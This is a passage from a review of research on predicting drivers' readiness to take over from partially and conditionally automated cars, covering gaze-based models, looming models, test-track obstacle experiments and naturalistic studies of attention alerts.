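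They used tasks with moving objects, which some researchers consider closer to driving, rather than the useful field of view test itself. In one, participants tracked four of eight balls moving around a virtual cube. In another, they steered a ball with a mouse to avoid a growing number of others. These tasks test the useful field only indirectly, but if success depended on spreading attention widely, people who did well in them should have had an advantage.

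The 113 drivers, aged 20 to 60, each faced one critical takeover in a simulator. They read scrolling text on a side screen for about six minutes while the car drove at 110 km/h. Two seconds after the text stopped, the car in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead, and the takeover request sounded immediately. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane, and the first was in the driver's blind spot within three seconds.

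Sixty-three drivers avoided a collision. Most of them stopped or slowed sharply and then moved over behind the second fast car, while 22 merged between the two fast cars. The other 50 drivers collided with at least one vehicle, usually the first fast car.

The speed formula could not distinguish successful from unsuccessful drivers here, because everyone was travelling at 110 km/h and would have the same 46° field. If it predicted success for all of them, it would be right 56% of the time. Also, the car that most of the unsuccessful drivers hit was behind them and then in their blind spot, outside a forward field of any width.

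Schnebelen and colleagues then tested combinations of 15 measures to find the one that best predicted the outcome. Their chosen model used five measures and was right for 71% of drivers. It identified 50 of the 63 successes but only 30 of the 50 failures, so it would have classed as ready 20 drivers who went on to crash.

The strongest predictor was spatial memory, measured by having participants repeat a sequence of squares on a grid. Scoring one standard deviation higher raised the odds of success by about 56%. Following a single ball accurately with the mouse and driving more kilometres a year also raised the odds. Neither of the tasks with several moving objects was among the five predictors. A model that included the ball-tracking score did nearly as well, with 36 errors instead of 33.

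Oddly, people who were better at ignoring distractions and stopping an action they had begun were more likely to crash. The researchers suggest that these people ignored the road while reading and then found it hard to shift their attention away from the text. Eye tracking could test that explanation.

The 71% is probably optimistic. The researchers tested each model by leaving out one driver at a time, which is a fair check on a single model. But they used the same check to choose from 32,767 combinations of measures, and some of that many will fit a particular group of drivers by luck. They also shuffled the five chosen measures 10,000 times, and no shuffled version did as well. That makes chance a less likely explanation, but it does not correct for how they chose the five. When they compared successful and unsuccessful drivers on one ability at a time, no difference would have survived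 a correction for the number of comparisons.

This is modest evidence that drivers' abilities matter, but it gives no evidence that a wide spread of attention is one of the important ones. A proper test of the useful field of view in takeovers would still be worthwhile, especially with people over 60. Even if the score predicted takeover performance, it would have limited use in monitoring, because it stays the same when the driver picks up a phone. A car might use the score to give some drivers earlier warnings, but not to tell whether they are ready now.

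### Keeping a record of glances

Glance-history models address the gap in the tunnelling formula by tracking what the driver has looked at. One well-known example, the AttenD algorithm, gives each driver a two-second buffer. The buffer drains in real time while the driver looks away from the road and refills when they look back, after a delay of a tenth of a second. A look at the mirrors or speedometer drains it only after the first second. When the buffer is empty, the algorithm treats the driver as distracted.

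Suppose a driver looks at a phone for 1.2 seconds, at the road for half a second, and at the phone for another 1.2 seconds. The buffer falls from 2.0 to 0.8, recovers to 1.2, and then reaches zero. A rule against single glances longer than two seconds would have missed this, although the driver looked at the phone for 2.4 of the 2.9 seconds.

AttenD is a set of rules, so it needs no training data, but its rules may not suit automated driving. The buffer refills after about two seconds of looking at the road. In Lu's clip experiment, people took several times as long to reach their best count of the nearby cars, so a driver who had spent 40 seconds reading would get a full score long before working out the surrounding traffic. A version for automated cars could refill more slowly after a longer look away from the road, but researchers would have to check the refill rate against real takeovers.

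The observable readiness index relies on human judgement instead. Observers watch footage of drivers in an automated car and rate how ready they look. A neural network then learns to reproduce the ratings from the drivers' gaze, hands, posture and feet. An advantage is that the index accounts for a phone in the hand or a foot far from the pedals, both of which can slow a takeover. However, its accuracy is measured by how closely it agrees with the observers. They cannot see when a driver looking steadily at the road is thinking about something else, so a model that matches their ratings perfectly will also miss this.

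Knowing whether the driver's eyes are on the road is evidently not enough to estimate takeover readiness. *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time* (Zhou, Yang and de Winter, 2021) cites work by Braunagel and colleagues in which this information alone predicted readiness with about 60% accuracy.

### Predicting awareness from gaze

Zhou and colleagues tried to estimate what drivers knew about the traffic. They used recordings of 32 people, all in their twenties, who watched 33 traffic clips of 1 to 20 seconds and rebuilt each scene, as in Lu's experiments. The researchers scored the rebuilt scenes on the number of cars, their positions and their relative speeds, and combined these into a single score from 0 (worst) to 1 (perfect).

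The inputs included the number and length of fixations, the size of the jumps between them, pupil diameter, and how often people looked at the road and each mirror. The researchers used a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. With the nine most useful eye measures, the model's predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.72 and were off by 0.096 on average.

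That correlation seems high given the model's errors. Ordinary linear regression on eye measures had a only slightly larger average error, 0.102, but a correlation of just 0.36. Judging by how widely the scores must have varied, the better model's errors fit a correlation nearer 0.45. The researchers ran the two models in different software, which may explain the mismatch.

The most useful eye measure was the number of fixations on the rear-view mirror. More fixations there went with better awareness, while more fixations on the road ahead went with worse awareness. This is weak evidence for tunnelling, because people who had not looked in the mirror could hardly be expected to reconstruct the traffic behind them, however wide their field of view.

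Another problem with counting fixations is that the count partly reflects how long people had to watch, since they have time for more fixations in a 20-second clip than in a one-second clip. When the researchers included clip length in a fuller model, it was the most important predictor. Clip length has no equivalent in a car that monitors its driver continuously.

A carmaker would also need the model to work for drivers who weren't in the training data, and it is unclear how well it would. The researchers divided the 1,056 viewings into ten parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other nine. They don't describe keeping all of one person's viewings in the same part. If they didn't, the model could have learned someone's habits in training and then been tested on the same person, which could make the results look better than they would for new people.

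*Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou, 2024) added skin conductance, heart rate, age, gender and knowledge of automated cars. The data came from 44 people who played Tetris on a tablet while a simulated Level 3 car drove at 35 mph and occasionally prompted them to take over. Every 30 seconds, participants rated their own awareness from 0 to 3. The model's predictions correlated at 0.78 with those ratings, and their average error was 0.71, almost a quarter of the scale.

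The two most important predictors were age and knowledge of automated cars, neither of which changes during a drive. This is a concern if the model is to be used to monitor drivers. Suppose a 45-year-old always rates their awareness as 1 and a 24-year-old always rates theirs as 3. Once the model has been trained on some of their ratings, it can predict the rest from age alone, without learning anything about awareness. The researchers had about 37 ratings per person and, like Zhou and colleagues, do not report keeping each driver's ratings entirely in either the training data or the test data.

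Self-ratings are also a weak label for awareness. Predicted awareness tended to be higher for participants who looked at the game more often and lower for those who looked at the centre of the road more often, which the researchers call counterintuitive. Some players may have felt more in control than they were, but the study cannot establish whether they did.

### Predicting the takeover itself

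Other researchers predict how the driver will take over without first estimating awareness. DeepTake, a neural network that combines several types of data, predicts whether the driver intends to take over, when, and how well. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its accuracy as 83% to 96%. Some of these outcomes are harder to predict than others, and an accuracy figure means little unless we know how common each outcome was. If 90% of takeovers were good, a model that always predicted a good takeover would be 90% accurate but would never identify a poor one.

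Predicting the quality of control just after a takeover seems harder. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment that covered only the first three seconds. Its model used several physiological and contextual measures to classify control as good or bad, and achieved an F1 score of 64%. An F1 score combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects.

One approach simulates a driver with human limitations. The simulated driver misjudges distances, with larger errors for vehicles further away. It tends to avoid objects that approach quickly, and its actions take effect after a delay. It learned to drive by trial and error on computer-generated motorways.

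When a real person takes over, the program runs many copies of the simulated driver with different settings. It compares their paths with what the person is doing, gives more weight to the copies that match, and uses them to predict the next few seconds. A person who brakes late, for example, will match copies with a longer delay.

The researchers tested the adaptive model with 41 people aged 20 to 35 in a full-size simulator. At 100 km/h, participants had to avoid roadworks in their lane after watching the road, watching a video, playing a phone game or reading a book. The adaptive model detected more of the hazardous takeovers than non-adaptive versions, and detected them earlier. Its estimates of the drivers' limitations also changed along with their eye movements.

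This could help a car correct a bad takeover that has already begun. The car can't use it to decide whether to hand over control, because the program has to observe the person driving. The model also has no term for where an object lies in the driver's view, so it treats two cars at the same distance as equally hard to judge, even if one is straight ahead and the other is far to the side.

### Models that start from the hazard

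The image of an obstacle gets larger as the car approaches it, slowly at first and then very quickly. Researchers call this looming. To measure it, they divide the rate at which the image grows by its current size. At a steady closing speed, the result is one divided by the time to collision. For example, a driver travelling at 100 km/h who is 60 metres from a stationary car will hit it in 2.2 seconds, which gives a value of 0.46 per second.

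In evidence-accumulation models, drivers add up such signals over time and act when the total passes a threshold. In *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021) reviewed 60 articles on driver models and considered this approach the most promising for braking. Of the models they reviewed, only evidence-accumulation models could reproduce the finding that people take over later when they have more time. These models also suit silent failures, because the signal comes from the road rather than an alarm.

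In a simplified example of how gaze affects braking, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) is 100 metres from a stationary vehicle. The driver starts to brake when the accumulated looming reaches 0.5, a threshold invented for this example. For the first 1.5 seconds, the driver may be looking at the hazard, slightly away from it, or at a phone. The weight is the share of the looming signal that the driver picks up during that time.

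| Gaze for the first 1.5 seconds | Weight | Braking starts after | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the hazard | 1 | 2.0 s | 61 m |
| Slightly away | 0.5 | 2.5 s | 51 m |
| At a phone | 0 | 2.9 s | 42 m |

Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop, so the phone user has about two metres to spare. Unlike the speed formula, this model gives different answers for different drivers at the same speed, and for the same driver facing different hazards.

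McDonald and colleagues noticed that models of whether drivers brake or steer had largely ignored gaze eccentricity (here, the angle between the driver's gaze and straight ahead). They analysed 286 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. Drivers braked without steering in 249 of them and did both in the other 37. The researchers trained a model to distinguish these two responses using the time to collision, the location and duration of the driver's last glance, and whether there was room to change lanes.

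They report an accuracy of 95.9%, which is hard to trust. Because so few drivers steered, the researchers duplicated those cases at random to balance the data. They say they used 30% of the data for testing, which would be 86 of the original events. Their exact percentages are impossible with a test set of that size, but 139 correct answers out of 145 would produce them. This suggests that they duplicated cases before splitting the data, in which case the test set would have included copies of training cases. Always predicting braking would have been right for 87% of the original events.

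The time to collision when the driver reacted was the most important input, and a car cannot know that in advance. The eccentricity of the last glance mattered less, and its effect did not match what a tunnelling model would predict. Drivers who had just looked far to the side sometimes steered into a free lane, and the researchers suggest that they may have been checking their blind spot. A large glance angle can therefore mean that a driver is distracted or preparing to avoid a crash.

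These were all manual drives, and the model predicts which manoeuvre a driver chooses, not whether they are ready. The researchers also ran a simulator experiment with 64 people in automated vehicles following one another closely. Some participants received alarms, while others had silent failures. Models based on looming described the drivers' responses better than simpler reaction-time models. This supports using the approach for automated driving, although predicting who will fail to brake is harder than describing how people braked.

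| Study | What it predicted | Data | Result | Tested on unseen drivers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schnebelen and colleagues | Takeover without a collision | 113 drivers, one takeover each | 71% correct | Yes, but the same drivers decided the choice of model |
| Zhou and colleagues | Accuracy of rebuilt scenes | 32 people, 1,056 viewings | Correlation 0.72 | No split by driver described |
| Avetisyan and colleagues | Self-rated awareness | 44 people, 1,634 ratings | Correlation 0.78 | No split by driver described |
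| McDonald and colleagues | Braking, or braking and steering | 286 manual-driving events | 95.9% correct | Doubtful, because of duplicated events |

### How much depends on the situation

A readiness model based only on measurements of the driver may leave out a larger influence, the driving context. In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), 38 people took over a simulated car in six conditions. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there or a crashed vehicle blocking the left lane. Before the takeover request, participants had no task, held a conversation, or did an auditory memory task.

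With no task, people needed about 15.1 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for the crash. They also braked harder for the pedestrian, and their speed varied more. The tasks had no significant effect on how long the manoeuvre took, but they altered some details of speed and braking in the crash scenario.

This supports including the hazard in any estimate of readiness, but it doesn't show that the driver's state hardly matters. The researchers measured the time from the driver's first steering or pedal input until the driver had stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard. This leaves out any delay before the first input, and the time is likely to be longer with a moving pedestrian, however alert the driver is. The pedestrian always came before the crash in the experiment, so people had more practice by the time they reached the crash. Both tasks also left the eyes free, unlike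 a phone or a book.

Participants had fewer skin-conductance responses when they were doing a task than when they only had to watch. They also rated the drives with the memory task as less demanding than those without it. Azimi and colleagues suggest that supervising the car may itself be demanding, or that people neglected the task to watch the road. A monitor that treated frequent skin responses as a sign of overload would have rated participants as most overloaded when they had no task.

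The study did not use these signals to predict how well drivers took over. It found that the type of hazard changed behaviour more than the two mental tasks did, but this does not show that context matters more than anything a sensor can measure about the driver.

### What a visual-field term could add

Including peripheral vision in one of these models could still be useful. Biswas and Admoni point out that a system that ignores it may give unnecessary alerts, and that people tend to switch off systems that give too many.

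Their red-ball experiment suggests that such a term should include both distance from the driver's gaze and time since the eyes settled somewhere new. The balls that drivers missed were 33° from their gaze on average, compared with 26° for those they detected. About 82% of the missed balls, but only 62% of all balls, appeared in the first half-second after the eyes had settled. By these figures, a ball that appeared in that half-second was about 2.7 times as likely to be missed as one that appeared later.

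Yet the field did not seem to narrow after each eye movement and then widen again. If it had, the balls that drivers missed later in a fixation should have been further out, and they were not. The experiment was small and did not control how busy the drivers were, but it supports the proposal by Bickerdt and colleagues to estimate the chance of detection instead of drawing a boundary.

In the looming example, that estimate would replace the invented weight of 0.5. It would depend on how far the hazard is from the driver's gaze, how long the driver's eyes have been still, and how conspicuous the hazard is. The benefit might be small, because when Radlmayr let drivers monitor traffic with their peripheral vision during another task, they took over no better.

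A fair test would use silent failures in a Level 2 simulator, because an alarm would prompt drivers to look up. The car would travel at several speeds, and hazards would appear at different angles from the driver's gaze. Hazards close to the gaze and far from it would have to be about equally easy to notice under low workload. Some drivers would only supervise, while others would also have a visual or mental task.

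Researchers would then build the model in steps, fitting each version to some drivers and testing it on others. The first version would use glance history, speed, looming and the type of hazard to predict whether each driver avoided a crash. The next would add a chance of detecting the hazard that falls with its angle from the driver's gaze. If this improved predictions for the test drivers, it would justify including peripheral vision in the model.

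That alone would not be evidence for tunnelling, because detection falls with angle even in relaxed drivers. To separate tunnelling from general interference, the researchers would also have to compare two versions of the model, one in which speed or workload makes detection fall more steeply with angle and one in which it lowers detection equally at all angles. Tunnelling would add to an estimate of readiness only if the first version predicted crashes better.

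The test would need many drivers, since a hazard is unexpected only the first time each driver meets it. With 113 drivers, as in the experiment by Schnebelen and colleagues, an accuracy of 71% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a real improvement of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 drivers, the standard error would fall to about 1.4 points.

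## Test-track and road studies of drivers using partial automation

Some drivers using partial automation hit an obstacle they are looking at, even with their hands on the wheel. Reminders get drivers to look up and hold the wheel, but within a few weeks drivers learn to satisfy the reminders while doing other things. These findings come from studies of real cars on closed tracks and in everyday traffic. Using real cars removes some of the doubts about simulator studies but introduces others.

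### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 106 Volvo employees each supervised a car that followed another around a rural test track at up to 70 km/h. For half an hour, the supervised car steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. Then the lead car swerved, revealing an inflatable car or a full garbage bag in the lane about three seconds ahead.

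For 30 of the participants, the car braked by itself at the last moment. For the other 76 it did nothing, and 21 of them (28%) hit the obstacle.

All 76 drivers were told about the system's limits. Sixteen read a two-page manual telling them to supervise the car as they would in normal driving. The other 60 had half an hour of training, usually in a classroom and up to two weeks beforehand. The training covered the situation they would face, in which the car fails to detect an object on the road and the driver has to brake or steer. Everyone got reminders if they looked away too much, and half of the trained group also got reminders to hold the wheel.

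| Instructions | Reminders | Obstacle | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Eyes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Car | 5 of 15 |

The training made little visible difference. Among drivers who encountered the bag and had only eye reminders, 31% crashed after reading the manual and 27% after the training. The groups were so small that the training could have prevented many crashes without the experiment showing it. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel could also have had an undetected benefit, but 9 of the 30 trained drivers who had to hold it crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who did not have to.

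In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used videos of the same 76 drivers to time their responses. The obstacle first came into view as the car passed over a crest, about 11 seconds before reaching it. The car in front then hid the obstacle again until it swerved. In the trained group, the typical driver visibly reacted, for example by stretching to see better, about 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle. But the typical driver began to steer only 1.3 seconds before reaching it if required to hold the wheel, and 1.6 seconds before if not.

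Drivers who met the inflatable car reacted two seconds earlier than those who met the bag, presumably because the car is bigger, but noticing it sooner did not make them steer significantly earlier. This complicates any measure of readiness based on the visual field, because the obstacle was straight ahead and drivers did not need peripheral vision to see it.

A third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel, nearly half never began to steer, and none braked. The swerve left about 60 metres, and a car slowing from 70 km/h at 5 metres per second squared needs 38 metres to stop. Drivers therefore had just over a second to start braking, though they could start steering around the obstacle later than that.

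### Did they expect the car to act?

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to an "expectation mismatch", in which the driver sees the obstacle but expects the car to deal with it, and realizes too late that it won't. One participant who crashed recalled thinking "no it might handle this". Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although they had been told it might not.

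This fits the looming models discussed earlier, in which a driver acts once enough evidence of an approaching collision has built up. Drivers who expect the car to brake will let the image of an obstacle ahead grow faster and for longer before acting, because they would also see it grow just before the car braked. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a similar result for adaptive cruise control. When it failed silently, its users braked later than people using ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to expect the car to brake.

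Of the 46 drivers who said they had trusted the car a lot to handle the situation, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 who reported low trust did. However, the researchers asked about trust after the event, which weakens the evidence that trust explains the crashes. Drivers who had just hit a garbage bag without steering may have reported high trust to explain why they didn't react. A rating taken before the obstacle appeared would be much better evidence.

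Some drivers may also have noticed the obstacle too late. Ten of the 21 who crashed said they had not perceived it until the car in front swerved, although their eyes were directed towards it when it first came into view. Their problem may have begun before they made any prediction about what their own car would do.

Gaze was still related to crashing. All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road in the last two seconds. But among the 60 trained drivers, 38% of those who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. Pipkorn and colleagues also describe an analysis by Tivesten and colleagues of the half-hour before the obstacle. It linked crashing to three patterns: looking at the road too little, looking at its centre unusually much, and responding slowly to reminders. The first was the most common, found in 70% of those who crashed.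 An eye-tracking monitor could therefore have detected warning signs in some of the drivers who crashed, but it would have missed others.

The 28% crash rate should not be generalized to real roads. There was no other traffic, the obstacle was soft, and two test leaders sat in the back, one of them a backup driver. Some participants who crashed said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous, and two said they had decided not to intervene. No comparison group met the same obstacle while driving manually, so we do not know how many people would have hit it without automation.

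Despite these problems, the experiments show that a driver with eyes on the road and hands on the wheel can still fail to act. Holding the wheel may still help with other automation failures. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver already holding it might counter-steer by reflex if the car steered abruptly the wrong way. They also cite an experiment in which drivers who ignored visual reminders then had to hold the wheel, and more of them corrected a silent lane drift.

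Victor and colleagues tested whether drivers learn from seeing the car fail. For the 16 people who had read the manual, they made the car drift slowly into the next lane after 15 minutes. Six did nothing, and the car eventually steered back on its own. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag, so one harmless drift was evidently not enough to keep everyone on guard.

### A track study in which nobody crashed

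*Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) reports a very different result with another 17 Volvo employees on a rural test track. The car again followed another car at up to 70 km/h, but this time it simulated a Level 3 system. A hidden driver in the back seat drove while participants played a game on a tablet. Then, 9 to 11 seconds before the first cone of a mock road-work zone, the car signalled them to take over.

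All 17 drivers switched the automation off well before the cones and steered through without crashing. If the true crash rate had been 28%, as in the obstacle experiments, the chance of no crashes would have been less than 1%.

The researchers looked for after-effects of automation, meaning worse driving after taking over than in ordinary manual driving. Each person drove through the cones during manual driving, after 4.5 minutes of automation, and after 14 minutes of automation.

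| Average | Manual | After 4.5 minutes | After 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | | 2.9 s | 3.5 s |
| Time to the first cone when steering began | 3.0 s | 3.4 s | 3.2 s |
| Top speed | 65 km/h | 68 km/h | 68 km/h |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.3 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |

The after-effects of automation were small. People drove a little faster and less smoothly after it ended, perhaps because they lost speed while finding the accelerator and then hurried to catch up with the car in front. They began to steer slightly earlier than in manual driving, whereas drivers in simulator studies had begun later.

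To switch the system off, drivers had to hold down two buttons for 0.6 seconds. Takeover times were longer after 14 minutes mostly because four drivers let go too soon and had to try again, a delay that a camera could not have predicted from their eyes. Without those four drivers, the average was 3.1 seconds.

### Why the two results differ

The cones were an easier test than the obstacle, partly because participants had already driven through them twice by hand before first using the automation and knew what was coming. This practice may also explain why they steered earlier after automation than in the manual run used for comparison, which always came first. The cones also required careful steering rather than the emergency manoeuvre needed for the obstacle.

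The takeover request probably mattered more. It told drivers that the car would not handle the next stretch, so they had no reason to form the mistaken expectation that Victor and colleagues describe. It also came 5 to 7 seconds before the cones were visible. In many simulator experiments the request and the hazard appear together, so drivers have to find the wheel and pedals while the hazard is approaching. The time this takes may explain some of the poor driving that researchers have attributed to automation.

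A closer comparison in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) supports this. No drivers crashed when a simulated Level 3 car issued a request before they met the same kind of obstacle as in the earlier experiments. These drivers had been free to ignore the road, yet they did better than those who had been supervising it. Some of the supervising drivers were not ready, even though they were watching the road, because they did not know they had to act.

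That is no argument for letting Level 2 drivers play games, since the request worked only because the experimenter knew that something was coming.

A takeover request doesn't immediately restore drivers' attention either. Pipkorn found that drivers on public roads looked at the road less than in manual driving for up to 15 seconds after a request, partly because they look at the instrument display. In the cone study, most drivers looked at the display before the road.

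### A pink teddy bear on the motorway

Researchers cannot put obstacles in front of drivers on a public motorway, but they can test whether drivers notice something unusual. In *Bears in Our Midst*, Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2021) attached an oversized pink teddy bear in a high-visibility jacket to the back of a car. The car overtook each of 31 participants three times during an hour's drive on Interstate 70 in Maryland, staying in view just ahead for about 30 seconds each time. Afterwards, the researchers asked the participants whether they had seen anything odd.

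Eight drivers did not remember the bear, and of the 23 who did, only seven knew that it had appeared three times. The eight had experienced inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere. In the best-known demonstration, many viewers of a film of people playing basketball miss a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

Everyone drove the same model of Mercedes. Of the twenty people with no experience of partial automation, ten drove with the system off and ten with it on. Eleven regular users also drove with it on. Almost all the regular users noticed the bear. Of the three groups, the newcomers who drove with the system on noticed it least often.

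The researchers suggest that supervising an unfamiliar system takes up attention, while a familiar one frees it. This is plausible, but the regular users had chosen to own or use such cars, so they may have differed from the newcomers in other ways. The study also had no group of regular users driving with the system off. They might have noticed the bear just as often, which would mean the automation gave them no advantage.

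In a second test, participants had to say which of ten landmarks they had passed. Newcomers using the system scored 75%, compared with 61% for newcomers driving manually. But twice as many of those using the system knew the route well, so the scores are only weak evidence of the system's effect.

The eye data are more useful for judging readiness. The table shows where drivers looked during ordinary driving, when the bear was not in view.

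| Share of time | Missed the bear (8 people) | Saw it, wrong count (16) | Saw it, right count (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the road ahead | 76.9% | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| Edges of the view and sides | 3.5% | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Rear-view mirror | 2.6% | 4.1% | 4.3% |

Drivers who missed the bear looked at the centre of the road more than the other drivers did. A monitor that scored attention by time spent looking there would have rated the least aware drivers as the most attentive. The groups are tiny and the differences are only a few percentage points, so these numbers are not a sound basis for setting a threshold. They are consistent with the analysis by Tivesten and colleagues, in which gaze that stayed unusually close to the road centre was one of the warning signs.

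Gaze concentration does not show what people could have detected away from where they were looking, so it is not evidence for tunnelling. The bear was also in front of the drivers for half a minute at a time while they were mostly looking forward, so a narrow field of view is unlikely to explain why drivers missed it three times.

### What changes over weeks of everyday driving

Longer studies give less reason than the bear study to think that experience makes partial automation safer. In naturalistic studies, cameras record people in everyday driving, with no experimenter in the car and no staged events.

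The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has run several of these studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes a study led by Ian Reagan, in which ten people spent a month driving a Volvo S90, whose Pilot Assist system steers and controls speed. IIHS later found errors in the team's video coding and corrected the results. After a month with the system, drivers were more than three times as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, and 17 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel.

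Ratios like these are hard to interpret without the baseline rates. A 17-fold rise could be from 1% of the time to 17%, or from 0.1% to 1.7%, which would matter much less. With ten drivers, one or two who stopped holding the wheel could also account for much of the change.

Reagan's team did a follow-up study of 29 people who each had an S90 for four weeks. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that they ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than when driving unassisted. Volvo updated the software twice during the project. People who drove before the final update were distracted more often with the system in the second half of the month than in the first. Those who drove after it were distracted more than 30% of the time from the start, and this barely changed.

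Reagan could not say whether the final software update, which included changes to the attention reminders, was to blame for how drivers behaved after it. By then the researchers were recruiting only people who did a lot of motorway driving, and such people may behave differently in any car. All the groups were more distracted with the system than without it, and none became more attentive with experience.

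This does not necessarily contradict the bear study. Regular users may have more attention to spare and notice more when they look at the road, but also spend more time looking elsewhere. The bear study lasted an hour, and its participants knew cameras were filming them in a borrowed car, so it could show what experienced users are able to notice but not how they behave on a dull commute.

### Are assisted drivers looking away because of the automation?

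European naturalistic data show a similar loss of attention to the road. Morando (2019), in *Drivers' response to attentional demand in automated driving*, found that drivers generally looked at the path ahead less when the car helped with speed or steering. Morando's work and that of Pipkorn, Gaspar and Carney both indicate slightly longer glances away from the road with assistance than in manual driving.

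In the part of Victor and colleagues' track research without reminders, all 30 drivers looked away from the road for more than two seconds at least once, despite instructions to supervise the car. Eleven looked away for more than eight seconds, and one stared at the middle of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds. One person was asleep when the obstacle appeared. That track had no traffic, however, and Morando found that drivers paid more attention when other vehicles were around and adapted to changes in light, with or without automation.

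Road comparisons are hard to interpret because drivers choose when to switch the automation on. Suppose drivers look away 20% of the time on quiet roads and 10% in heavy traffic, whether or not they are using automation. If 80% of assisted driving takes place on quiet roads, drivers will look away for 18% of it. If only 20% of manual driving takes place on quiet roads, they will look away for 12% of it. Automation would appear to increase looking away by half, even though it had no effect. Reagan's team reduced this problem by studying motorway driving, but one motorway can be much busier than another.

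The danger of looking away also depends on the situation. If two cars travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the driver behind avoids a crash by braking within the time gap between them. A manual driver who looks away for 1.5 seconds just as the car ahead brakes, and then needs another second to react, will hit it if the gap is two seconds but not if it is three. Adaptive cruise control usually keeps a sensible gap and brakes automatically when the car ahead slows. Morando therefore argues for judging inattention together with the traffic and the risks that automation removes.

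This is a fair objection to counting glances alone, especially for ordinary braking by the car in front, which these systems handle well. It applies much less to an obstacle the car cannot detect, where neither the gap nor the cruise control will help.

### How drivers adapt to alerts

Reminders changed where drivers looked in Victor and colleagues' experiments. Without reminders, 11.3% of a typical driver's glances away from the road lasted more than two seconds. With reminders and fuller instructions, the figure was 7.0%, and nobody looked away for more than eight seconds.

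But the share of time drivers spent looking at the road rose only from 79% to 82%, a smaller change than the disappearance of long glances suggests. Drivers replaced long glances away from the road with shorter ones and looked away more often, about 660 times an hour instead of 570. Shorter glances are probably safer, since a driver who looks up every second or two has more chances to spot a problem.

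Those drivers had half an hour to get used to the reminders, but Alexandra Mueller's team at IIHS and MIT gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot monitored attention only by detecting whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly. If it detected nothing, it showed a message and a flashing blue light. Drivers could dismiss these by nudging the wheel, tapping a stalk or turning a dial. If they didn't, the alerts escalated, and eventually the car stopped and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

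Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers set off 3,858 alerts, or about one every three miles. In about half of them, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving the wheel enough, so many drivers got alerts when they thought they were already doing what was required. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 alerts went beyond the initial reminder.

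Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. The videos showed that drivers became less attentive over the month, even though escalations fell. Around the time of the alerts, they increasingly looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. They also let go again sooner once an alert stopped. They had learned how the alerts worked and how to keep them from escalating.

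So alerts change behaviour, but they restore only the behaviour that the sensor measures. IIHS's president, David Harkey, made the same point about people trained to think that attention means nudging the wheel. A camera that tracks the eyes measures something closer to attention, though a driver could learn to avoid its alerts too, by glancing up every few seconds. This month-long study cannot show how much drivers would do this, because its car did not use a camera to judge attention.

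The most serious alerts came from very few people, with one driver causing 12 of the 16 lockouts. An average over 14 participants is a poor guide to a driver like this, who may need monitoring the most.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers used to systems that switch off when the driver steers are less willing to steer or hold the wheel in tricky situations than drivers whose cars let them share the steering. If this willingness carries over to behaviour, shared steering might also help with expectation mismatch, because a driver who regularly corrects the car has less reason to think it can manage alone.

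### What happens in real takeovers

The studies so far involved few drivers, and most covered a single car brand. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected a far larger set of recordings, covering 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Some recordings come from their own driving in Florida. The others come from volunteers who use openpilot, either to drive the car or only to record while the factory system drives. Each clip shows the road for ten seconds before and after the system switched off.

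| What the driver was doing | Takeovers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in lane or following another car | 6,329 | 38% |
| Turning | 4,192 | 25% |
| Stopping for a light, stop sign or similar | 3,090 | 19% |
| Changing lanes | 2,581 | 16% |
| Unclear or unusual | 254 | 2% |

About 60% of takeovers were part of a turn, a lane change or a stop for traffic control. Drivers can usually anticipate and plan for these, so these takeovers are weak evidence of how drivers respond to unexpected events.

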